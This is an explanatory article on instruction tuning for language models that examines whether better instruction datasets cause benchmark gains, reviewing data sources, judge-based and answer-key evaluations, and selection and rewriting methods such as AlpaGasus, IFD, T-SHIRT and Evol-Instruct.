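# Do better instruction datasets cause benchmark gains, and what do the gains measure?

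## Instruction tuning, its datasets and its benchmarks

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text. The base model continues whatever text it receives, and little in its training teaches it to answer requests. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*, it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop at a sensible point. Developers therefore train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable answers, until it responds to instructions in general. Many papers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

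Many papers report that training on better instruction-answer pairs produces a better assistant. Researchers filter the pairs, rewrite the answers or make the instructions harder, and scores on standard benchmarks go up. It is less clear that the improved pairs caused the rise, or that a higher score means a more capable model.

### One pair and its loss

Take the instruction "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the answer "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." Software splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the answer, the model sees the instruction and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. With x for the instruction and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the loss is

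L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Training adjusts the model's weights to make L smaller. A probability of 0.1 for "Dodoma" adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, so the model uses it but isn't trained to write it. Wang and colleagues give the prompt zero weight in the loss for this reason, and LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the release of an early open chatbot, follows the same rule.

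Most of the tokens in this answer train the model to reply to a question with a full sentence and then stop. Only one word states the geographical fact, and the base model may well have learned that fact in pretraining.

Two groups that train on the same file can also give its examples different weights, depending on how they average the loss. If a batch holds one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, the long answer makes up 99 percent of an average over all tokens, but averaging within each answer first gives the two equal weight. In *Tülu 3*, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced a gap in scores between two training codebases largely to this difference, and settled on equal weight per token.

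### Where the pairs come from

People wrote the earliest pairs, often by adding instructions to existing research tasks. Natural Instructions has 193,000 examples from 61 such tasks, according to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, a survey post on the public datasets. Writing pairs from scratch is expensive, and the resulting sets are smaller. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 pairs, and the OpenAssistant project gathered 11,000 conversations from volunteers. The LIMA set has only 1,000 training pairs, most picked from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

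Having a language model write the pairs is cheaper. Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from people and two from its own earlier output, and prompted it for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers, and a filter dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances. When one of the authors checked 200 instances, only 58 percent had a correct and acceptable answer. Yet tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format, so the model may have been learning format.

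GPT-3 here both generated the training pairs and was tuned on them. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) instead used a stronger model, OpenAI's already tuned text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 pairs for under $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model with seven billion parameters, on these pairs took three hours. The tuned model picked up text-davinci-003's style, including its fairly short answers. It also made well-written factual errors, such as giving Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. Evol-Instruct, a later method, starts from the Alpaca pairs and prompts a model to rewrite them into harder ones.

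Logs of chatbot use are a third source. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT.com, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and tuned LLaMA on them to make Vicuna. The instructions in such logs come from real users and run over several turns, but the answers come from a chatbot, so Vicuna is trained to imitate another model, as Alpaca is. LMSYS did not release its dataset, and later work mostly used a community reproduction. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to this use, and took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, another log collection, instead.

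### How researchers score the result

Some tests have a known correct answer. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and Natural Questions covers short facts that people had searched for on Google. HumanEval requires small Python programs, which are run against test cases. IFEval's questions are open-ended, but it belongs in this group because each question includes a requirement that a program can check, such as a reply in exactly three paragraphs. This check does not measure the quality of the reply.

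Even these scores should be reported with their evaluation settings. Lambert and colleagues report 86.2 on HumanEval, with ten attempts allowed at each problem, for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning on their data. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.5 for the same base model tuned on the same data, with one attempt allowed.

Open-ended requests, like a travel post about Hawaii, have no answer key. The usual substitute is a judge: a strong language model that reads the answers and rates them or picks the better of two. Judges have biases, a taste for long answers among them. The best-known tests of this type are:

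- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, with 80 questions of two turns each. GPT-4 marks every turn out of ten.
- AlpacaEval, which reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a second version corrects for length, since longer answers had raised the score.
- Arena-Hard, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes as 500 difficult user prompts, with GPT-4 comparing each answer to a fixed baseline from another version of GPT-4.

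Model judges are a substitute for human comparison. On Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues also introduced, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Human judgment is also imperfect, since two human experts comparing MT-Bench answers picked the same winner 81 percent of the time, excluding ties.

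Both model judges and people usually produce a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a reference. For example, Alpaca's five student authors compared it blind with its teacher model, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The win rate is 90 / (90 + 89), or 50.3 percent. With 179 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 179), about 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 58 percent. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If there had also been 21 ties, counting each as half a win would leave the rate at about 50 percent, while counting only outright wins would give 90 out of 200, or 45 percent.

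A win rate can also give a very different impression from a ratio of scores. LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 had scored both models on 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 percent. On the same questions, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better only 45 percent of the time. The score ratio is generous, since even the untuned LLaMA-13B got 74 percent of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared those two.

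### Two questions about a gain

When a new dataset raises a score, one question is whether the quality of the data caused the gain. Wang and colleagues ran an early experiment on this. They kept all their instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 write new answers, and tuned GPT-3 again. Human raters scored the new model 10 percent higher. Keeping the instructions constant was good design, but the new answers differed from the old ones in several ways at once. They were presumably more often correct, and they came from a stronger model with its own style and typical length. Any of these differences could have caused the gain.

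Comparisons between whole datasets are harder to interpret. Djuhera and colleagues held the base model and the training settings fixed and changed only the data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.7 over 14 tests before tuning. It reached 50.3 with the Tülu 3 data, 51.4 with SmolTalk, a mix built for small chat models, and 47.7 with an older set called Orca. Even Orca produced 6.0 of the 9.7 points gained with SmolTalk. The 1.1-point difference between SmolTalk and the Tülu 3 data has many possible explanations. For example, 70 percent of SmolTalk consists of conversations with several turns, compared with 5 percent of the Tülu 3 data, which has more mathematics. Papers also define "quality" differently. Wang and colleagues meant correctness as a person judged it, while Djuhera and colleagues used ratings from a language model.

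Chance could also explain some gains. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a difference of 2.6 points, which is larger than some published gains.

The other question is what the gain measures, even if the data did cause it. There are four possible interpretations, and more than one can apply to the same score.

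A model that scores higher after instruction tuning may have gained skill, meaning that it now solves problems it could not solve before, or it may have learned a style, meaning the format, tone and length that a judge scores highly. Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on a selection of 3,000 ShareGPT conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 while MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With the full collection, which had 77 times as many tokens, MT-Bench was almost unchanged at 6.00 and MMLU reached 47.1. The small set seems to have taught the style almost completely. The larger rise in MMLU with the full collection looks more like skill, though practice with exam-like questions might explain part of it. These 2023 models are long out of date, but few later experiments separate the two explanations so cleanly.

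A gain may also occur because the training data resembles the test. Lambert and colleagues wrote 29,980 training pairs around the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. When they removed these along with similar synthetic maths and coding pairs, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the average over all tests fell only from 60.1 to 58.6. The data clearly raised the IFEval score, but we cannot tell from that score whether the model now follows precise instructions in general or mainly those 25 types.

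The last reading is better alignment, meaning that the model does more of what its users and developers want, including being honest and declining harmful requests. Papers on judge-scored tests often use the word more narrowly. Zheng and colleagues write of alignment with human preferences and acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety. Preference scores and safety scores can move in opposite directions. When Lambert and colleagues left out the WildChat conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 12.4 to 7.5 percent, while the average on their safety tests rose from 93.1 to 95.2.

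### Where instruction tuning stands in 2026

Commercial developers publish little about their tuning data, so the open recipes are the best guide to current practice. In these recipes, instruction tuning is the first of three stages after pretraining. The second is usually direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In the third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when a program finds them correct. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts for the first stage of Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 data, reports 2.1 million examples for the first stage and 150,000 pairs for the second. The approach was still in use in October 2026. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adapts the Tülu 3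 recipe, and *WildTrace* (2026) runs all three stages on the Olmo 3 base model.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage. These are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without a written chain of reasoning:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
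| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (constraints unlike IFEval's) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The IFEval score nearly reaches its final value after the first training stage, while most of the gain in mathematics comes later. The gap between the IFEval and IFBench scores is consistent with overfitting to IFEval, but it would also appear if IFBench were harder.

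Instruction tuning can produce high maths scores. Olmo 3 Think, a sibling of the same size, scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after its first stage of tuning, before any preference training. That stage used answers with long reasoning traces written by stronger models. But when Ettinger and colleagues tuned this model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, its performance got worse. The same kind of answer helped in the DPO stage, where it was paired with much poorer answers from a tiny model. So how useful an answer is as training data depends partly on what the model can already do and on how the training uses it.

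The base models have also changed. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining, so their base model had already been trained on many instructions with answers before instruction tuning began. A gain over that model therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a gain over the GPT-3 model that Wang and colleagues started with.

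## Selecting the best examples from a dataset

The easiest way to improve an instruction dataset is to remove its bad examples. Generated datasets contain many of them, as Wang and colleagues found when they checked a sample of their own dataset.

Most selection methods follow the same procedure. Researchers choose a score to define a good example and compute it for every pair in the pool. They sort the pairs by score and work down the list, often skipping any that closely resemble a pair they have already taken, or adding pairs on topics that have become scarce. They stop at a fixed number of pairs or a cut-off score. Then they tune a base model on the selected pairs and compare it with the same base model tuned on the whole pool. Some papers add a random baseline, a model tuned on a random sample of the same size, because a smaller set could do better for reasons unrelated to the score.

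### Choosing by hand

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, largely by hand. They wanted varied requests, with answers that all had the tone of a helpful assistant. They took 400 pairs from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of research tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They used simple rules for part of the selection. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top one for its question, have a score of at least 10 from the site's users, run to between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and not be written in the first person.

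LIMA is LLaMA 65B tuned on these pairs. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than LLaMA 65B tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca pairs. GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave similar results. All of these models are long out of date, but the paper made small, careful datasets a serious option. The experiment was designed to test the hypothesis that tuning mainly teaches format and manner, and the paper presents the results as strong support for it.

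Only the comparison with Alpaca uses the same base model, but it doesn't show that careful selection caused the difference. LIMA's answers were written by people, not by a language model like Alpaca's, and they are long, averaging over 500 tokens for Stack Exchange and about 1,800 for wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues did not train a 65B model on 1,000 random pairs from the same sites for comparison.

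They came closer to comparing against a random baseline in a smaller experiment with LLaMA 7B. They tuned one copy on 2,000 Stack Exchange pairs that had passed their filters and another on 2,000 unfiltered pairs. ChatGPT graded the answers from one to six, and the copy tuned on filtered data scored about half a point higher. The filters selected for votes, length and tone at once, so it isn't clear which of these helped. Pairs from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, did worse than the filtered Stack Exchange pairs, and they suspect the lack of variety was the cause. Adding more filtered pairs, up to 16 times as many, made no visible difference.

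Adding a missing type of example improved the model's replies. The 1,000 pairs included no conversations, and after the authors added 30, the share of replies they rated excellent in ten test conversations rose from 45 to 76 percent.

### Grades from a language model

Choosing examples by hand is slow, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, prompted ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of each Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. They kept every pair graded 4.5 or higher, which reduced the pool from 52,002 pairs to 9,229, and tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on the result with Alpaca's training script.

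GPT-4 compared these models with the ones tuned on all the data, using 730 prompts from four test sets, and rated the filtered version better on all four sets. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won on 63 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on about 9,000 randomly chosen pairs, and the filtered data gave better results, both in GPT-4's judgment and on four tests with known answers. Some of the margins are tiny. On HumanEval, the 7B model scored 12.20 percent with filtered pairs and 11.59 with random ones, a difference of one problem out of 164. On MMLU, an exam-style test, the same model scored 36.9 with random pairs, 38.8 with filtered pairs and 40.9 with the full pool. Selecting pairs by grade therefore worked better than selecting them at random, but discarding more than four fifths of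 the data still lowered the MMLU score.

Filtering examples by their accuracy grade also changes the mix of topics. The filter removed 82 percent of the whole pool but 88 percent of the coding examples, leaving only 85 coding examples. The 7B model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage in coding over the model trained on the full data, although it matched or beat that model on 22 of 29 skills in one of the test sets. Chen and colleagues did not balance the topics, and they conclude that a step for doing so is needed.

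Another limit of an accuracy grade is that a trivial question with a perfect answer gets full marks. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines three properties: the complexity of the instruction, the quality of the answer and the diversity of the selected set. Its method, DEITA, uses ChatGPT to label some pairs for complexity and quality, then trains scoring models on those labels. The scoring models rate the whole pool, and a limit on similarity keeps out near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues report that their models matched or beat the best open models of the time, which had ten times as much training data. This result compares finished models from different groups, so it is weak evidence about the selection itself. Later papers test the selection more fairly by running DEITA and other methods on the same pool.

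### Instruction-following difficulty

The instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD, needs no grader. It measures how much the instruction helps a model to predict the answer:

IFD = (average loss on the answer, given the instruction) / (average loss on the answer alone)

Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the answer is "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." Without the instruction, a model cannot predict that the text will be about capitals or Tanzania, so its average loss might be 3.0 per token. With the instruction, the loss might drop to 0.15, because most of the answer repeats words from the question. The IFD is then 0.15 / 3.0 = 0.05. If the instruction is instead "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" and the answer is a 500-word story, the instruction makes the word "lighthouse" easier to predict the first time it appears, but after that nearly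 all the context comes from the story itself. If the loss is 2.5 without the instruction and 2.4 with it, the IFD is 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96.

A low value means the model can already get from the instruction to the answer, so it presumably has little to learn from the pair. A high value means the instruction helped little, which users of the score take to mean that the pair is hard and therefore informative. They discard pairs at 1 or above, where the instruction didn't help at all. The highest-ranked pairs are therefore the ones just below that cutoff, which is a little awkward.

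In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) credit the score to Li, Zhang and colleagues but define it with perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this version equals exp(loss with the instruction − loss alone). It gives 0.06 for the Tanzania pair and 0.90 for the story. Both versions equal 1 when the instruction leaves the loss unchanged, but they can rank pairs differently. If the instruction lowers one pair's loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and another's from 1.0 to 0.5, the first pair has the higher ratio of losses (0.75 against 0.50) but the lower ratio of perplexities (0.37 against 0.61). Anyone reusing the score should check which version a paper uses.

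Neither version measures whether the answer is true. Suppose the Tanzania answer gave Dar es Salaam, and the wrong name added 0.3 to the average loss both with and without the instruction. The ratio of losses would rise from 0.05 to 0.14, so the false answer would rank above the correct one. The ratio of perplexities would not change.

Fu and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Many tokens in an answer depend almost entirely on the words before them in the answer, not on the instruction. After "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model predicts "Einstein" whatever the question was. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the scorer, about 22 percent of the answer tokens in one dataset were of this kind. The score is also sensitive to wording. In one instruction about four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" made it drop sharply.

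The T-SHIRT method computes IFD only on the tokens whose probability the instruction changes most. It then recomputes each pair's score 30 times, each time adding small random noise to the pair's numerical representation. It shortlists the pairs with the highest average scores, twice as many as needed, and keeps the half whose scores varied least.

Fu and colleagues tested several selection methods on Alpaca-GPT-4, which pairs 52,000 Alpaca-style instructions with answers from GPT-4. Each method selected 5 percent of the pairs. The table gives the average over six tests with known answers and over two judge-scored tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

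| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, known answers | Llama 3.1 8B, judge-scored | Qwen2.5 7B, known answers | Qwen2.5 7B, judge-scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 53.9 | 7.2 | 66.6 | 10.2 |
| Random 5% | 55.1 | 6.8 | 61.1 | 15.6 |
| Longest answers | 59.3 | 9.4 | 70.3 | 16.7 |
| DEITA | 58.1 | 8.0 | 69.2 | 16.5 |
| IFD | 60.0 | 7.7 | 70.5 | 15.8 |
| T-SHIRT | 60.9 | 8.1 | 70.8 | 17.7 |

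All the selection methods beat the random sample, but choosing the longest answers worked about as well as using elaborate scores. The random sample beat the full dataset in two of the four columns, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence here that a method selects good examples.

Most of T-SHIRT's average lead over the random sample also comes from one test, the grade-school maths test GSM8K. With Qwen, T-SHIRT leads by an average of 9.7 points on the tests with known answers, and GSM8K, where the scores are 87.2 and 33.1, contributes 9.0 of those points. The average lead on the other five tests is less than one point. The same base model scored 77.1 on GSM8K when tuned on the full data. It seems more likely that the model tuned on 2,600 random pairs gave its answers in a form the marking program couldn't read than that it lost its ability to do arithmetic. With Llama, GSM8K accounts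 for about two thirds of the lead.

T-SHIRT scores 0.9 points higher than plain IFD on these tests with Llama and 0.3 points higher with Qwen. When Lambert and colleagues changed only the random seed, their average score varied by as much as 2.6 points, though they used a different model and set of tests.

### Using one example to test another

Language models can learn from a worked example in the prompt without being trained on it, which researchers call in-context learning. Two recent methods use in-context learning to score training data.

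Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, propose a measure called the Model Instruction Weakness Value, or MIWV. For each pair, they find the most similar other pair in the pool and put it in the prompt as a worked example. Then

MIWV = (average loss on the answer with the worked example) − (average loss without it)

If the loss is 1.2 without the example and 1.5 with it, the MIWV is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues keep the samples with the highest values, reasoning that a model lacks an ability if it does worse even after seeing a relevant example. But the value can also be high because the pool contains nothing similar and the "relevant" example distracts the model, so a high MIWV doesn't necessarily indicate a missing ability. They acknowledge this and welcome it as a source of diversity.

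Their headline claim is that the top 1 percent beats the full dataset. From the Alpaca pool that is 520 pairs. They tuned LLaMA2-7B on them, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the full-data model on 1,030 prompts. The result was 1.127 on a scale where 1 means equality:

score = (wins − losses) / comparisons + 1

The paper's "win rate" of 1.127 means that wins exceeded losses by 12.7 percent of the prompts. It isn't the share of comparisons won. On four tests with known answers, the average score rose from 55.3 to 56.2. Selections larger than 1 percent scored even higher with the judge, and the top 15 percent reached 1.248.

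Jiang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on random samples of 1, 5, 10 and 15 percent of the Alpaca data. With GPT-4 as the judge, all four did worse than the model trained on the full set. This makes the selected subset's win over the full set stronger evidence for selection, at least on judged answers.

Their retests of other methods are harder to interpret. On one set of 218 prompts, 10 percent subsets chosen by the original IFD procedure scored only 0.761 against the full data. Superfiltering, which computes IFD with GPT-2 instead of the model being tuned, scored 1.101. DEITA scored 1.032 and MIWV 1.178. With so few prompts, the standard error is around 0.06, so the ranking of the top methods is unreliable. The gap between the two versions of IFD is too large to attribute to this error, which suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the formula.

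Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, score a pair by how much it helps with other pairs. For each candidate, they cluster related pairs and keep, from each cluster, the pair whose instruction DEITA's scoring model rates as most complex. They then put the candidate in the prompt as a worked example and measure how much the IFD of each kept pair drops. A drop counts for more when the pair is less similar to the candidate. They select the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any too similar to one already chosen.

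They selected 10 percent of Alpaca-GPT-4 and 10 percent of WizardLM, a set made with Evol-Instruct, and tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each selection. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare these models with models tuned on the full datasets, using the same scale as Jiang and colleagues. The new method scored between 1.17 and 1.31 across the four combinations of dataset and model. The GPT-2 version of IFD scored slightly lower in three combinations and higher in the fourth.

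Results were less uniform on the tests with known answers. With the WizardLM pool, training on the full data gave the best GSM8K score on both base models, 55.4 with Llama against 52.8 for the best subset. Han and Huang also observe that selecting by different scores improves different abilities, with IFD ahead of DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 and DEITA ahead on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This holds for Llama with Alpaca-GPT-4, where IFD leads by 14.9 to 12.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DEITA leads by 40.9 to 35.5 on BBH. With WizardLM, however, IFD leads on BBH with Llama, and DEITA leads on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, so the pattern is not a sound basis for choosing between the two scores.

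These main experiments had no random baseline. Han and Huang ran one only in a medical test, using 30 percent of a set of medical questions and answers. On MedQA, an exam-style test, Llama scored 29.5 with random pairs, 46.0 with selected pairs and 44.2 with all of them. On the medical part of MMLU, the corresponding scores were 45.7, 65.3 and 71.3. Selected pairs clearly beat random ones on both tests, but they beat the full set only on MedQA.

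### Balancing grades and topics in TuluTalk

The experiments so far mostly use old or small datasets. Djuhera and colleagues applied selection to two large modern ones, the Tülu 3 data and SmolTalk. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded each instruction from very poor to excellent and labelled its topic. It also graded the answers in multi-turn conversations, while a separate reward model scored the answers in single-turn ones.

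They began with samples of about 100,000 examples from each source. Keeping only excellent instructions with highly rated answers left 80,000, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3 over 14 tests after tuning on them. As with AlpaGasus, the filter changed the mix of topics. Requests for information made up only 12 percent of the selection, compared with 20 percent of SmolTalk and 25 percent of the Tülu 3 data. They then relaxed the thresholds for topics that had become scarce, which added 3,000 examples and raised the average to 48.6. But tuning on the plain SmolTalk sample, which had the original mix of topics and no further quality filter, gave a higher average of 48.9. That sample was somewhat larger, but it is the closest the study has to a random baseline.

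On the full pools, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6 with the curated set, TuluTalk, and 51.4 with SmolTalk, the better of its two sources. TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 23 percent fewer than SmolTalk and 14 percent fewer than the Tülu 3 data. The model scored 50.7 when trained on both sources merged without selection, nearly two million examples, so selection did better than adding data. All 14 tests have known answers, and no judge was involved. Djuhera and colleagues did not train on 808,000 random examples from the merged pool, a comparison that would have shown whether the grades were responsible for the improvement.

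A lead of 0.2 points on one model could easily be chance, but TuluTalk had the highest average on all five base models tested, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The safest conclusion is that the recipe used 14 to 23 percent fewer examples without lowering the average score.

### How far the definitions disagree

These papers all claim to select high-quality data, but their methods would often select different examples. The correct answer about Dodoma should get full marks from a grader that rates accuracy, as in AlpaGasus, but IFD would rank it near the bottom of the pool. A long, fluent story with a factual error could get a low accuracy rating and a high IFD ranking.

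Researchers also disagree about difficulty. Liu and colleagues select complex instructions, and IFD is meant to find pairs that are hard for the model. Djuhera and colleagues had difficulty labels for every example but left difficulty out of their recipe because the labels had almost no relation to the ratings of the answers. Jiang and colleagues select pairs for which a similar example doesn't help the model, whereas Han and Huang select pairs that help the model when used as examples.

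Han and Huang measured one of these disagreements. They ranked the examples in Alpaca-GPT-4 and WizardLM by IFD and by a simpler version of their own score, then compared the top 10 percent of the two rankings. The top lists shared 10.1 percent of their examples on Alpaca-GPT-4 and 14.4 percent on WizardLM, while two random lists would share about 10 percent. Over each whole dataset, the rankings agree moderately, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relation as negative.

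Even so, the two methods produced nearly equal results on Alpaca-GPT-4 with Llama, 1.198 for IFD and 1.215 for the new score. The final selection also used extra weighting and a limit on similarity, so its overlap with the IFD subset may differ slightly from 10 percent. But if two largely separate subsets improve a model by about the same amount, neither contains the only good examples in the pool. The gain may come from something both subsets share, or from their smaller size alone. Training on a random 10 percent would have helped distinguish these explanations.

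## Making instructions harder and rewriting answers

Selection can only pick pairs already in the pool, so if nearly all are easy, selecting by any score will yield few hard ones. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the pairs by making the instructions harder, improving the answers, or both.

Evol-Instruct is the best-known method for making instructions harder. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued that people who write instructions for datasets get tired, are rarely experts, and mostly write easy requests. They therefore had a language model write the hard ones.

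### How Evol-Instruct works

The method puts an existing set of instructions through several rounds of rewriting. In each round, software picks one of six prompts at random for every instruction and sends it to a language model (ChatGPT, in the original experiments) along with the instruction. Five of the prompts deepen the instruction:

- Add a constraint or requirement.
- Increase the depth and breadth of the question.
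- Replace general concepts with more specific ones.
- Ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning.
- Add input data to work on, such as a table or a piece of code.

The sixth prompt asks for a completely new instruction from the same domain, which should be rarer but about as long and as difficult.

The deepening prompts ask for a version of the instruction that is only "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT and that people can still understand and answer. Four of the five limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. The fifth adds input data, which doesn't fit within that limit, so it includes worked examples instead. Xu and colleagues wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the tuned model generalize worse.

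Here is an invented example of three rounds:

| Round | Operation | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | None | What is the capital of Tanzania? |
| 1 | More depth | What is the capital of Tanzania, and in which year did the government decide to move it there from Dar es Salaam? |
| 2 | More reasoning | The same, plus: Explain step by step how the location of each city could have influenced the decision. |
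| 3 | Rarer instruction | Which city does Bolivia's constitution name as the capital, and which city houses the government? Explain step by step how the civil war of 1899 led to this. |

After each rewrite, the same model answers the new instruction. The seed instruction requires one fact, while the second-round version requires two facts and an argument. Harder instructions therefore lead to longer answers, with more places for mistakes.

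A filter then looks for failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if any of these is true:

1. ChatGPT judges that the new instruction has the same constraints, depth and breadth as the old one.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that the model couldn't do the task.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
4. The new instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

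The old instruction then returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. None of the four rules tests whether an answer is correct, so the pair would pass even if ChatGPT confidently gave the wrong year for the Tanzanian decision.

Xu and colleagues started with the 52,000 Alpaca instructions and had about 250,000, including the seeds, after four rounds. Four rounds could add at most 208,000, for a total of 260,000, so the filter seems to have rejected only about 5 percent of the rewrites. One prompt in six starts a new instruction, so an instruction has a (5/6)⁴, or 48 percent, chance of going through four successful rounds without being replaced. More than half of the final-round instructions are therefore not just elaborations of the original seeds.

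### WizardLM against Vicuna and ChatGPT

Xu and colleagues created WizardLM by tuning LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these instructions, sampled to match the number of conversations used for Vicuna. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets, so the source of the answers can't explain a difference between the two models. But Vicuna's examples are whole conversations, and the training setup may differ too, because Xu and colleagues compared against the published Vicuna model instead of training their own.

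Ten annotators ranked answers from WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written which. They used Vicuna's 80 questions and a new test of 218 questions, which Xu and colleagues had collected from online forums, platforms and open-source projects. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points (27 questions) higher than Vicuna's on the new test and 3.8 points (three questions) higher on Vicuna's test. When GPT-4 judged the answers, WizardLM again led clearly on the new test, and the two models were roughly equal on Vicuna's.

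It made sense to build a new test because Vicuna's mostly easy questions reveal little about how models handle complex requests. The new questions also came from people, not from Evol-Instruct. But when a method's inventors also build its test, they choose which skills to include and how many hard questions to ask, knowing what the method is meant to be good at. These choices can unintentionally favour the method. A lead on a hard test that another group had already built would be much more convincing. Without one, the safest reading is that WizardLM did better than Vicuna on one mix of questions and about equally well on another.

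The test and the training data may also be hard in different ways. One test question, rated 10 out of 10 for difficulty, is a ten-word request for a simple version control system in C++. It is hard because the program is long and has many parts, whereas Evol-Instruct often makes an instruction harder by adding requirements to the text.

Over the whole new test, annotators preferred ChatGPT to WizardLM by 40.8 percent to 28.0. Surprisingly, they preferred WizardLM on questions with a difficulty of 8 or more, by 42.9 percent to 35.0. But when GPT-4 graded the answers to these hard questions, WizardLM's score was only about 88 percent of ChatGPT's.

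Xu and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that people liked tidy, vivid formatting and, when answers were otherwise about equally good, gave extra credit to code and maths answers that worked. If formatting explains the preference, the result is weak evidence that WizardLM handles complex instructions well. Working code would be evidence of skill, but GPT-4 scored WizardLM well below ChatGPT in code, maths and reasoning. Chance could also explain the 7.9-point lead, since its standard error would be about 6 points even if all 218 questions had been in the hard group.

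### Evolving programming problems

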